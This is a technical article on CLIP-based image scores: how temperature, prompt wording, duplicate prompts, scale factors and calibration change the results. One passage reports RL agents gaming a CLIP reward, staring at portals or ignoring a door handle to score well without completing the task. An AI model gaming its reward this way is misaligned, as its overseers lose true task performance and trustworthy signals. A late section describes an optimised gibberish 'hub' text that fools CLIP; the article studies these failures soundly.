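CLIP similarity is good evidence that an image fits a prompt when the image resembles the photographs in CLIP's training data. CLIP-IQA's correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 with human ratings support this. The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar images, such as those from Minecraft, where the original CLIP failed, and for fine distinctions, such as crossed arms.

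An image may match the prompt "Happy photo." exactly and still not be what anyone wanted. The improvement from CLIP-IQA to CLIP-IQA+ suggests that ordinary sentences can also be a poor way to express a preference everyone shares, since learned prompts recovered much more of people's ratings from the same image encoder.

Temperature does not affect how a single antonym pair ranks images, so it doesn't matter if a researcher needs only their order. When the score is used as a reward, its size matters too. In Minecraft, an agent hunted cows only when 1/N was subtracted from the score.

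Robustness matters most when the score is used for training. Scoring a fixed set of photographs doesn't require it, and picking the best of eight candidates requires only a little. Baumli and colleagues offer some evidence of robustness, since their agents did not exploit the reward in the time available. The agents that stared at portals and the robot arm that ignored the door handle are evidence against it, because both settled on a view that scored well without completing the task.

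## What the softmax temperature changes

A bank score depends on the temperature τ as well as on the picture and the prompts. Every row of the table below uses the same image, which has a cosine similarity of 0.26 with "a beautiful photo" and 0.24 with "an ugly photo", but the score ranges from close to 0.5 (a tie) to nearly 1 as τ changes.

| τ | Logit scale | Gap in cosine divided by τ | Bank score |
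|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.999999998 |

A score of 0.88 means little unless the researcher states the temperature, τ. In a bank of two prompts, τ changes only the size of the scores. In a larger bank, it can also change which of two images scores higher.

### Two prompts: the order stays the same

Write d for the gap s₁ − s₂, so that the score is σ(d/τ). Suppose image A has a larger gap than image B. Dividing both gaps by the same positive number leaves A's larger, and the sigmoid function always rises. So, for every τ above 0:

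if d_A > d_B, then σ(d_A/τ) > σ(d_B/τ)

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order in which an antonym pair ranks images, so a researcher who only wants to sort them can ignore τ. Rank correlation with human ratings depends only on that order, so it doesn't change either.

Rounding creates one practical exception. In 32-bit floating point, σ(x) rounds to exactly 1 once x passes about 17, so at τ = 0.001 all images with gaps above roughly 0.017 tie. Sorting by the gap itself avoids this.

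Linear correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and it does depend on τ. In this invented example, the gaps of four photographs rise in equal steps with people's ratings:

| Human rating | Gap | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 | Score at τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
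| 4 | 0.03 | 0.507 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Linear correlation with ratings | | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Wang and colleagues report both rank and linear correlations for CLIP-IQA. The linear correlations are 0.727 on KonIQ-10k, 0.594 on LIVE-itW and 0.735 on SPAQ. Another researcher could reproduce the rank correlations with any τ, but would need the same τ to reproduce the linear ones.

Thresholds move too. A two-prompt score passes a threshold t when

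d > τ log( t/(1 − t) )

For t = 0.9, the gap must exceed 0.022 at τ = 0.01 and 0.22 at τ = 0.1. Since nearly all of CLIP's cosines lie between 0 and 0.4, few images would have a gap of 0.22. At τ = 1 the gap would have to exceed 2.2, which is impossible because two cosines can differ by at most 2. An agent rewarded only above the threshold would then never earn a reward.

As τ falls towards 0, the score approaches 1 for every image with a positive gap and 0 for every image with a negative one. As τ grows, every score approaches 0.5, but the small remaining differences are nearly proportional to the gaps, because an image with gap d scores σ(d/τ), which is close to 1/2 + d/(4τ) when τ is large. The linear correlation at a high τ is therefore nearly the same as for the raw gaps.

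### Three prompts: the order can flip

With a third prompt, the proof no longer works, because no single gap determines the score. Suppose a bank has one wanted prompt and two unwanted ones, and two images have these cosines:

| | Wanted prompt | First unwanted prompt | Second unwanted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image X | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Image Y | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Which image wins depends on τ:

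| τ | Score of X | Score of Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.79 | Y |
| 0.0146 | 0.66 | 0.66 | Tie |
| 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.40 | X |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | X |

The values 0.07 and 0.01 are the temperature at which CLIP's training started and the lowest it could reach, and they give opposite orders.

To see why, write the score as a sigmoid again:

score = σ(e/τ), where e = s₁ − τ log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

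The sum runs over the unwanted prompts. The quantity e plays the part of the gap, but it changes with τ. As τ falls towards 0, the logarithmic term approaches the largest unwanted cosine, so images rank by their lead over the closest rival prompt. Y leads by 0.02 and X by only 0.01. As τ grows, the share in a bank of K prompts approaches

1/K + (s₁ − s̄)/(Kτ)

where s̄ is the image's average cosine over the whole bank. Every share tends to 1/K, and images rank by their lead over this average. X leads by 0.03 and Y by 0.013.

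Between these extremes, the score also depends on how many unwanted prompts have cosines close to that of the wanted prompt. Y's two unwanted prompts at 0.26 have the same effect as a single prompt at 0.26 + τ log 2. That is 0.267 at τ = 0.01 but 0.329 at τ = 0.1, which is well above the wanted prompt's cosine. Duplicated prompts affect a score in the same way.

Whether a low or high τ works better depends on what the unwanted prompts describe. If each one names a mistake that would spoil the image, such as the wrong number of dogs, a low τ makes sense because the score depends mainly on the most likely mistake. If the prompts are a loose sample of other things an image might show, a higher τ keeps one unusually close match from dominating the score.

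### Averages of several scores

Averaging scores can make the ranking depend on τ even when each score comes from only two prompts. For example, IQA-PyTorch, a toolbox of image-quality measures, includes a version of CLIP-IQA with five antonym pairs, which cover overall quality, sharpness, edge sharpness, resolution and noise (*Source code for pyiqa.archs.clipiqa_arch*). The code applies a softmax within each pair and averages the five results.

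An invented example with two pairs shows the problem. Image P is slightly ahead on both, while image Q is far ahead on one and slightly behind on the other.

| | Gap on pair 1 | Gap on pair 2 | Average score at τ = 1 | Average score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image P | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5050 | 0.88 |
| Image Q | 0.05 | −0.005 | 0.5056 | 0.69 |

At τ = 1, the sigmoid is almost a straight line over this range, so Q's large lead counts in full. At τ = 0.01, the curve flattens near the top, so a gap of 0.05 scores 0.99, not much more than the 0.88 for a gap of 0.02. Q's small deficit on the second pair lowers its score there to 0.38. A low τ therefore favours images that do fairly well on every pair.

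The same arithmetic applies when a researcher compares generators by their average score. If P and Q are generators and the columns are two images from each, Q has the higher average at τ = 1 and P has the higher average at τ = 0.01. So a ranking of generators can depend on τ even when the ranking of individual images does not.

Averaging the gaps before the softmax avoids this, since the result is the sigmoid of a single average gap. But a very large gap on one property can then make up for a serious fault in another. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.liqe_arch* uses the same order for another scorer, LIQE, averaging the scaled cosines over several patches of an image before applying the softmax.

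### Adding a constant to every cosine

Adding the same constant to all of an image's cosines doesn't change its softmax score, whatever the temperature τ or the number of prompts. The constant also cancels in CLIP's training loss. At τ = 0.01, for example, an image with cosines of 0.10 and 0.08 scores 0.88, and so does one with cosines of 0.30 and 0.28.

The cancellation also hides cases in which no prompt fits. An image with cosines of 0.10 and 0.08 may be abstract noise that neither "a beautiful photo" nor "an ugly photo" describes, but the softmax still gives the two prompts probabilities that sum to 1. Reporting the average cosine next to the bank score can help catch such images.

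Multiplying the cosines by a constant changes the score in the same way as dividing τ by that constant. If the gaps between cosines are half as wide in one checkpoint as in another, it needs half the temperature to produce the same scores.

Adding the same constant to every cosine leaves softmax weights unchanged, but it can change the weights that other methods produce. In ReCAST, Chen and colleagues define the improved distribution of images by weighting each image by its reward divided by the average reward. If two equally likely images have rewards of 0.30 and 0.28, their weights are 1.03 and 0.97. If both rewards drop by 0.20, the weights become 1.11 and 0.89, which favours the first image more strongly.

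### Gradients and saturated images

Some training methods adjust a generator by following the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which the score changes as the image changes. For two prompts with score p = σ(d/τ), the derivative of the sigmoid is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and the chain rule adds a factor of 1/τ:

dp/dd = p(1 − p)/τ

The table gives this gradient at τ = 0.01.

| Gap d | Score | Gradient |
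|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 0.00 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.993 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.99995 | 0.005 |

A score very close to 0 or 1 is saturated, meaning its gradient is close to zero. At a gap of 0.10, the gradient is about 5,500 times weaker than at a gap of 0. This can be useful because the generator gains almost nothing from pushing a good score higher. But the gradient is just as weak at a gap of −0.10, so the images that most need to improve provide almost no training signal.

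Lowering τ makes the gradient larger near a gap of 0 and smaller elsewhere. For a gap of 0.02, the gradient is 0.25 at τ = 1, 2.5 at τ = 0.1, 10.5 at τ = 0.01 and 0.000002 at τ = 0.001. The gradient is largest when τ is about 0.65 times the gap, or 0.013 here. No single temperature suits all images, and the best one for training rises and falls with the size of the gaps the generator currently produces.

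If the reward is the logarithm of the score, its gradient is (1 − p)/τ, which at τ = 0.01 stays close to 100 for very poor images and vanishes only for very good ones. Using the gap itself as the reward gives a constant gradient, but the reward then never levels off. Raising the gap from 0.10 to 0.12 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.02, so training keeps pushing the generator to exaggerate whatever CLIP responds to.

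In a larger bank, lowering the cosine of unwanted prompt j raises the wanted prompt's share at a rate of p₁pⱼ/τ. For image X above at τ = 0.01, the rate is 19.7 for the unwanted prompt with cosine 0.27 and 0.02 for the one with cosine 0.20. At τ = 0.1, the rates are 1.6 and 0.8. At a low temperature, training therefore focuses nearly all of its effect on the unwanted prompt with the highest cosine.

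Saturation also affects the many reinforcement learning methods that never compute the gradient of the reward. At τ = 0.01, two images with gaps of 0.08 and 0.10 differ in score by 0.0003, while images with gaps of 0 and 0.02 differ by 0.38. A method that weights images by their rewards would give the first two nearly equal weight.

### Scale factors in released scorers

Published formulas sometimes omit the scale factor that the code applies. Wang and colleagues' formula for CLIP-IQA applies the softmax to plain cosines, which is equivalent to τ = 1. Even a gap of 0.4 between the two cosines would then score only 0.60, so almost every photograph would score between 0.40 and 0.60. Such a narrow range would make it difficult to fit human ratings closely, yet they trained the two prompts for CLIP-IQA+ by minimising the squared difference between the score and those ratings.

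The README for the code that Wang, Chan and Loy released doesn't give a scale factor, but the official method probably uses CLIP's learned logit scale, which OpenAI capped at 100, and not the factor of 1 in the printed formula. IQA-PyTorch's version applies the softmax to a quantity called "logits_per_image". In the same toolbox, *Source code for pyiqa.archs.maclip_arch*, the code for a scorer called MACLIP, computes a quantity of that name by multiplying the cosines by the learned scale. According to a comment in the toolbox's CLIP-IQA file, its code for learned prompts follows the official code exactly.

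The toolbox's default CLIP-IQA also differs from the measure in the paper. It uses five prompt pairs instead of the single pair "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", so τ can affect how it ranks images.

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes a preference-tuned model, HPS v2, whose training divides the cosine between prompt and image by a learned temperature. The paper's reported scores are instead the cosine multiplied by 100, so Stable Diffusion 2.0's average of 27.48 on animation prompts corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.275.

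The two scales coincide only if the learned temperature is 0.01. A one-point lead for one image over another on the same prompt then corresponds to a predicted win probability of σ(1) = 0.73. At a learned temperature of 0.02, the same lead would correspond to a probability of 0.62. PickScore is also a Bradley–Terry model, so its outputs likewise give win probabilities only on the scale used in training.

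CLIPScore software also varies in how it scales the cosine similarity. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.clipscore_arch* keeps the original factor of 2.5, while Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, the documentation of another widely used package, gives a factor of 100. The table shows the score for a cosine of 0.30 under each convention.

| Scorer | Factor | Value for a cosine of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
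| CLIP-IQA, as printed | 1 | 0.30, before the softmax |
| MACLIP and LIQE in IQA-PyTorch | CLIP's learned logit scale | 30 if the scale is 100, before the softmax |
| CLIPScore in IQA-PyTorch | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| CLIPScore from Lightning AI | 100 | 30 |
| HPS v2, in training | 1/τ, with τ learned | 30 if τ is 0.01, before the softmax |
| HPS v2, as reported | 100 | 30 |

These factors matter when someone passes the scores through another softmax or adds scores from different models. For example, a CLIPScore of 0.75 added to an HPS v2 score of 27 has almost no influence on the total.

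### A second temperature for choosing images

A researcher can use finished scores to choose among images, and this step often has a temperature of its own. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) models people's choice among K generated images with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, use the same rule to select images for retraining a generator, and add a temperature. With T for this second temperature and rᵢ for the reward of image i:

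P(choose image i) = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/T)

τ applies to the comparison of prompts, while T controls how often the highest-scoring image wins. That image wins almost every time when T is near 0, and the choice gets closer to uniformly random as T grows.

When the reward is a score between 0 and 1, the choice is nearly random at T = 1. An image with a reward of 1 is only e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an image with a reward of 0. If one image in a pool of 100 scores 1 and the other 99 score 0, the best image has a 2.7% chance of being chosen, compared with 1% in a random draw.

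The remedy is to multiply the reward by a constant γ, which is the same as dividing T by γ. Falahati and colleagues do this in experiments with small images, where the reward is γ times a classifier's probability for a chosen class, such as airplanes. One of their tests of pool size used a γ of 10, at which the best image in the pool of 100 would win 99.6% of the time.

Rewards without an upper limit may not need a multiplier. In a text experiment by Falahati and colleagues, the reward was the negative of the number of words by which a text missed a target length. They set T to 0.5, so a text was e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to win as one that missed the target by one more word.

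A multiplier can't fully undo a poor choice of τ. Take two images with gaps of 0.02 and 0.01 in a two-prompt bank, and a γ of 10:

- At τ = 0.01, the scores are 0.88 and 0.73, and the first image is 4.5 times as likely to win as the second.
- At τ = 1, the scores are 0.5050 and 0.5025, and the first image is only 1.03 times as likely to win. A γ of about 600 would restore the ratio of 4.5.

Saturation is harder to repair. At τ = 0.01, images with gaps of 0.10 and 0.08 have almost equal scores, so γ would have to be about 5,000 to make the first 4.5 times as likely to win as the second. With that γ, the top image in an unsaturated set would practically always win. A researcher can avoid the problem by using the gap itself as the reward. The odds between two images then depend only on the difference between their gaps, and the researcher has only one temperature to set.

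### Is the score a probability?

A bank score lies between 0 and 1 and the shares add up to 1, like probabilities, but the score doesn't measure how likely the image is to be more similar to the first prompt. If the cosines are 0.26 and 0.24, the image is certainly more similar to the first prompt in CLIP's embedding space, yet the score is 0.88. Lightning AI's *CLIP Image Quality Assessment (CLIP-IQA)* describes the output as the probability that the image is more similar to the first prompt, which is wrong if taken literally.

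For a perfectly trained CLIP model at its learned temperature τ, exp(s/τ) for a given image would be proportional to how many times more often a text accompanies that image than images in general. The share of "Good photo." would then be the probability that it was the image's caption, given that the caption was one of the two prompts and that both were equally common on the web. The share would not have this meaning at any other τ.

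The score must be calibrated to be used as a probability, which means that its values match observed frequencies. If a classifier gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.8 for each of 1,000 pictures, about 800 of them should show dogs. Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. A researcher picks the τ that gives the correct labels the highest total log-probability on a set of labelled pictures not used in training. Changing τ doesn't affect which label has the highest probability, so the classifier's predictions stay the same and only its confidence changes.

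If a researcher calibrated τ in this way on pictures of dogs and cats and then applied it to "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", the scores would not be calibrated for preference. The dog and cat labels show how often CLIP is right when its similarity scores for the two animal names differ by 0.02, but not what the same gap means between two opinions. Each animal picture also has a correct label, so a score of 0.8 means that CLIP is right about 80% of the pictures with that score. When people disagree about a picture, a preference score of 0.8 should mean that 80% of them like it, even if the model predicts their opinions perfectly.

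In Wu and colleagues' data, ten annotators ranked each set of test images. Two annotators judging the same two images agreed 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and 93.1% of the time when they came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, the lowest-scoring generator in most of their benchmark. If a fraction q of people prefer the first image, two random people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Assuming the same split for every pair of images within each comparison, 65.2% agreement corresponds to a split of 78 to 22, and 93.1% to a split of 96 to 4. A calibrated model should therefore rarely give a win probability of 0.99 to an image from one of these Stable Diffusion versions over an image from the other.

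Even models trained on human choices can have poorly scaled rewards. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, argue that a Bradley–Terry reward is often a bad measure of how good an image is, even when the model predicts choices accurately. They replace the reward rᵢ of each image with its average predicted win rate against the other N − 1 images generated from the same prompt:

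calibrated reward = (1/(N − 1)) Σ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), over all j other than i

Converting rewards to win rates puts different models' rewards on a common scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't change the order of the images for a prompt, because the win rate rises with the reward rᵢ.

The method still depends on the scale of the original reward. Suppose three images have HPS v2 cosines of 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26. If the researcher multiplies these by 100, the calibrated rewards are 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19. With the plain cosines, they are 0.504, 0.500 and 0.496. The formula uses no human judgements, so the researcher can't determine from it which set is closer to the real win rates.

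### Fitting τ to human choices

A researcher can turn a bank score into an estimate of preference by fitting the temperature τ to people's choices. One way is to adapt the training loss that Wu and colleagues used for HPS v2. They trained much of CLIP with it, but a researcher can leave CLIP unchanged and fit only τ.

For each pair of images, let Δ be the first image's gap minus the second's, and let y be the fraction of people who chose the first. The predicted fraction is σ(Δ/τ). The best τ maximises

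Σ [ y log σ(Δ/τ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(Δ/τ)) ]

At the maximum, the prediction errors y − σ(Δ/τ), each weighted by Δ, add up to zero. Here is an invented example with ten people per pair:

| Δ | People who chose the first image | Prediction at τ = 0.01 | Prediction at the fitted τ of 0.0225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0.02 | 7 of 10 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.03 | 8 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

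CLIP's usual scale of 100 would make the predictions in this example far too confident, and a scale of about 44 fits well. If the gaps don't predict people's choices at all, the best fit is an infinitely large τ, which predicts 0.5 for every pair. If people tend to choose the image with the smaller gap, no positive τ fits better than predicting 0.5 for every pair, and the researcher needs different prompts.

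Comparisons between images don't show what fraction of people would call a single image good. For that, the researcher needs people's yes-or-no judgements of individual images, as well as a second number b:

estimated fraction = σ( (d − b)/τ )

The offset b corrects for one prompt being closer than the other to images in general. Suppose images are on average 0.015 more similar to "Good photo." than to "Bad photo.", and people are evenly split on an image with that gap. At τ = 0.01 and without an offset, the image scores 0.82. Raising τ moves this score towards 0.5, but it does the same to every other score, so changing the temperature can't replace the offset. The offset cancels when two images are compared.

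The researcher should test the fit on held-out images and keep all images made from the same prompt on the same side of the split. Wu and colleagues' 153,000 test comparisons come from only 400 sets of images. One person's ranking of nine images yields 36 comparisons that are not independent, and treating them as independent would make the fitted τ look much more certain than it is. The researcher must also refit τ for each checkpoint and each prompt bank, because the typical size of the gaps depends on both.

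## How the choice and wording of prompts change the score

Prompt pairs meant to separate good photographs from bad ones can perform very differently depending on their wording. Wang and colleagues put "good" and "bad" into three sentence templates and ranked the same photographs with each. On KonIQ-10k, "Good photo." against "Bad photo." reached a rank correlation of 0.695 with human ratings, while "A photo of good." against "A photo of bad." reached 0.116. Changing the temperature τ can't improve the second pair's correlation, because τ doesn't affect the order in which two prompts rank images.

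### Templates and adjectives

The table gives the rank correlations for all five wordings that Wang and colleagues report. Every row uses CLIP-IQA's usual encoder, the ResNet-50 without positional embedding.

| Wanted prompt | Unwanted prompt | KonIQ-10k | LIVE-itW |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good photo." | "Bad photo." | 0.695 | 0.612 |
| "High definition photo." | "Low definition photo." | 0.592 | 0.611 |
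| "High quality photo." | "Low quality photo." | 0.537 | 0.462 |
| "There is good in the photo." | "There is bad in the photo." | 0.214 | 0.347 |
| "A photo of good." | "A photo of bad." | 0.116 | 0.263 |

The two weakest templates may fail because they put an adjective where captions usually name an object, as in "a photo of good" instead of "a photo of a dog". Wang and colleagues suspect that less common adjectives work worse. They also found that CLIP performs poorly on photographers' terms such as "rule of thirds" and "long exposure".

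The best adjectives also depend on the photographs. "High definition" scores 0.10 lower than "good" on KonIQ-10k and the same on LIVE-itW. Adjectives probably matter more than the table shows, since Wang and colleagues collected candidates from benchmarks and photo-sharing sites and describe the ones they used as giving decent results. They also compared the wordings on the same datasets they used to evaluate CLIP-IQA, so 0.695 is an optimistic estimate of what a researcher's first guess would achieve.

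Changing the encoder had a smaller effect. ViT-B/32, with its positional embedding stretched to fit larger pictures, reached 0.634 on KonIQ-10k and 0.503 on LIVE-itW, compared with 0.682 and 0.583 for the ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues tested ViT-B/32 only with "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", so a template that fails on one encoder might still work on the other.

How well CLIP's scores match people's ratings can vary greatly, even among words of the same kind. *RePrompt* (Wang, Shen and Lim, 2023) compared CLIP's scores for six emotions with people's ratings of 1,980 images. The linear correlation was 0.61 for sadness, 0.42 for fear, 0.35 for disgust, 0.24 for anger, 0.08 for joy and −0.16 for surprise. In an antonym pair of joy and sadness, most of the useful information would probably come from sadness, the unwanted prompt.

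Wording matters for rewards too. Baumli and colleagues trained agents to open apps on an emulated phone, using one of four templates to state the goal:

- "Open [app]"
- "Open the [app] app"
- "Screenshot of [app]"
- "Screenshot of [app] on Android"

More descriptive and specific templates produced agents that did better on the true task. A verb such as "open" may help little because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows. "Screenshot of Gmail on Android" describes the screen after the agent has succeeded, whereas "Open Gmail" is an instruction.

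### Duplicate prompts

Adding a prompt can change a score even when it contributes no new information. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.25 with "a beautiful photo" and 0.24 with "an ugly photo", and the researcher adds a paraphrase with the same cosine as one of them. At τ = 0.01, the scores are:

| Wanted prompts at 0.25 | Unwanted prompts at 0.24 | Bank score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
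| 2 | 1 | 0.84 |

The last row adds up the shares of the two wanted prompts. In general, with n equally similar wanted prompts, m equally similar unwanted ones and a gap d between the two cosines:

bank score = σ( d/τ + log(n/m) )

Adding a second "ugly" prompt has the same effect as narrowing the similarity gap by τ log 2, or about 0.007 at τ = 0.01. This is a large change when images often differ by less than 0.01.

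If every unwanted prompt is a copy of the same one, all the scores fall but the images stay in the same order. In a more varied bank, a duplicate can reverse the order. Here is an invented example with one wanted prompt and two different faults:

| | "a beautiful photo" | "a blurry photo" | "a dark photo" | Score | Score after duplicating "blurry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image X | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
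| Image Y | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.252 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Suppose image X is blurrier, image Y is darker, and X scores higher when the list has one prompt for each fault. Adding a paraphrase such as "an out-of-focus photo" makes blur count twice, and X loses its lead. A long list of prompts can easily describe one fault several times and another only once, so the scores depend on how many synonyms the researcher happened to think of.

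The effect follows from a property of the softmax that choice theorists have debated since 1959, when R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom. It holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The softmax obeys it exactly, because the ratio of two shares is

p₁/p₂ = exp( (s₁ − s₂)/τ )

and no other prompt appears in the formula. Conversely, if every option has some chance of being chosen, any rule that obeys the axiom must give each option a share proportional to some positive value. In a prompt bank, that value is exp(s/τ). In the first example, "beautiful" keeps odds of 2.7 to 1 against each "ugly" prompt however many there are, so its share has to fall as their number grows.

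Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection in 1960. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) illustrate it with a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. A traveller may choose each option half the time when only two are on offer. The axiom then requires a probability of one third for each when all three are available. But a traveller who doesn't care about the colour of a bus would more plausibly take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. (Debreu's own example used a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors.)

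The two "ugly" prompts are like the two buses. A researcher can treat them as one option by averaging exp(s/τ) within each side of the bank instead of adding it up:

score = A_W / (A_W + A_U)

where A_W and A_U are the averages over the wanted and unwanted prompts. All three banks in the first table then give 0.73. This corrects for the number of prompts on each side, but not for a duplicate among different faults. Image Y would still overtake image X, because two of the three unwanted prompts would still describe blur.

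### Ways of combining prompts

Averaging exponentials is one of several ways to combine prompts, and the choice can change the result as much as the wording does. Take an image with cosines of 0.27 for "sharp", 0.24 for "blurred", 0.22 for "bright" and 0.24 for "dark". Four common methods give these scores at τ = 0.01:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Average the pair scores: one softmax for each pair, then the mean | 0.54 |
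| Average the similarities on each side, then apply a softmax | 0.62 |
| Average the text embeddings on each side, rescale to length one, then apply a softmax | 0.64 |
| Sum the shares of "sharp" and "bright" in one bank | 0.91 |

The sum is highest because the strong match with "sharp" dominates it. The average of the pair scores is lowest because the softmax limits how much the sharpness pair can contribute, so that pair can't fully make up for the image's darkness. The score from averaging the similarities falls in between because the leads and deficits simply add up.

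Averaging embeddings is convenient, since the researcher has to store only one vector for each side, but the rescaling can distort the scores. If c̄ is the average of a side's embeddings and ‖c̄‖ its length, then

cos(v, c̄) = (average cosine with the side's prompts) / ‖c̄‖

The mean of the normalized prompt embeddings has a length below 1 unless they are all identical, and it gets shorter as the prompts become more varied. The 0.64 in the table assumes a length of 0.9 on both sides. Suppose instead that an image has an average cosine of 0.24 with both sides, but the mean embedding has a length of 0.95 for the wanted prompts, which are close paraphrases, and 0.90 for the unwanted ones, which are more varied. Dividing by these lengths gives cosines of 0.253 and 0.267, and the score drops from 0.50 to 0.20 only because the unwanted prompts are more varied. Averaging the similarities instead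 of the embeddings avoids this.

The best evidence on combining prompts comes from object classification. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared one standard template, "A photo of a [class].", with 30 templates drawn at random from a list of 80 human-written ones, such as "A tattoo of a [class]." Combining the 30 templates raised CLIP's average accuracy across eleven datasets from 55.01% to 55.58%. Accuracy rose from 40.78% to 45.76% on satellite images but fell from 85.06% to 83.26% on breeds of cats and dogs.

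Roth and colleagues also compared ways to combine several descriptions of the same class. Averaging an image's similarities to all of them gave 56.05%, while taking only the best match gave 54.74%, slightly worse than using no descriptions. Summing shares at a low temperature behaves much like taking the best match, because the highest cosine contributes most to the sum. Averaging therefore seems safer for paraphrases of one idea. Summing makes more sense when the prompts describe different ways for an image to succeed or fail and any one of them is enough.

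### Random words in place of descriptions

The descriptions in that test came from the language model GPT-3, which listed features of each class, such as "a round shape" for a waffle. An earlier method, DCLIP, had improved CLIP's accuracy by adding such descriptions to the class names, apparently because they gave CLIP more features to match with the image. Roth and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". Their method, WaffleCLIP, uses the same 30 random additions for every class and averages the similarities.

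The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets with ViT-B/32.

| Text used with the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard template only | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |
| A broad category, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." | 58.96% |

Random text helped as much as the descriptions. On two other encoders, the descriptions scored slightly higher, at 69.14% against 68.95% on ViT-L/14 and 54.77% against 54.20% on the ResNet-50. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from averaging over many variants of a prompt. Each wording shifts the embedding differently, and these shifts partly cancel in the average. Adding random noise to the text embeddings did not help, so the variation has to come from changes to the text.

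The last two rows show that a prompt's meaning affects CLIP's accuracy. Descriptions of the wrong class lowered accuracy below that of the plain template, and adding a broad category helped, particularly with ambiguous names. "Boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, and adding "breed" makes it clear that the dog is meant. GPT-3's descriptions also changed more of CLIP's predictions than random words did, even on datasets where the random words gave higher accuracy.

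Better agreement with people's choices is therefore weak evidence that CLIP responded to a prompt's details. Suppose a researcher expands "a beautiful photo" into thirty prompts about balanced composition, soft light and so on, and the scores agree better with people's choices. The improvement may have nothing to do with composition or light. A fair control would be thirty prompts that keep "a beautiful photo", as WaffleCLIP kept the class names, and add random words. Only a gain over that control would suggest that the descriptions mattered.

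### Prompts that lie close to every image

A meaningless string can score higher than a sensible word. Wang, Shen and Lim used the image generator DALL·E 2 to make pictures from a sentence about a happy parent. One picture had a cosine of 0.1795 with the intended emotion, "joyful", and 0.1826 with the string "!@#$%". In a bank of those two texts at τ = 0.01, "joyful" would get a softmax share of only 0.42. This is a single picture, and the full sentence scored higher than either text, at 0.2068. But CLIP gives every string an embedding, and a meaningless string's embedding can be close to an image's.

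Some text embeddings are close to almost all image embeddings. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points tend to be among the nearest neighbours of many others, a problem called hubness. In a prompt bank, the prompt-only term m·q of the cosine measures hubness. A prompt with a large m·q lies close to the average image embedding m, which raises its cosine with every image.

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, searched for the text with the highest average cosine similarity to a set of images. They first showed that the embedding that maximizes this average points in the same direction as the average of the image embeddings. They trained a network to turn that embedding into text, then repeatedly replaced single tokens (words or word fragments) to raise the average similarity further. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the search took about three and a half hours on eight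 graphics cards and produced gibberish that begins "today color photo".

This one string had an average CLIPScore of 0.842 on test images from MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, while the captions people had written for those images averaged 0.759. The gap corresponds to a cosine difference of 0.033, which at τ = 0.01 would give the gibberish about 28 times the share of a correct caption. When Deguchi and colleagues added the string to a collection of captions, the proportion of images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first fell from 50.5% to 44.2%.

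OpenCLIP models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. For the three LAION-2B models in the study, the best string beat human captions on MSCOCO, the dataset used for the search, but fell slightly short of them on a second dataset, nocaps. No one would write such a string by accident, but ordinary prompts can be weaker hubs. All three strings that Deguchi and colleagues print contain "photo" or "photographer", probably because such words are common in the training captions. If a bank pairs "a beautiful photo" with just "ugly", the first prompt may therefore score higher for reasons unrelated to beauty. Using "photo" in every prompt reduces this risk.

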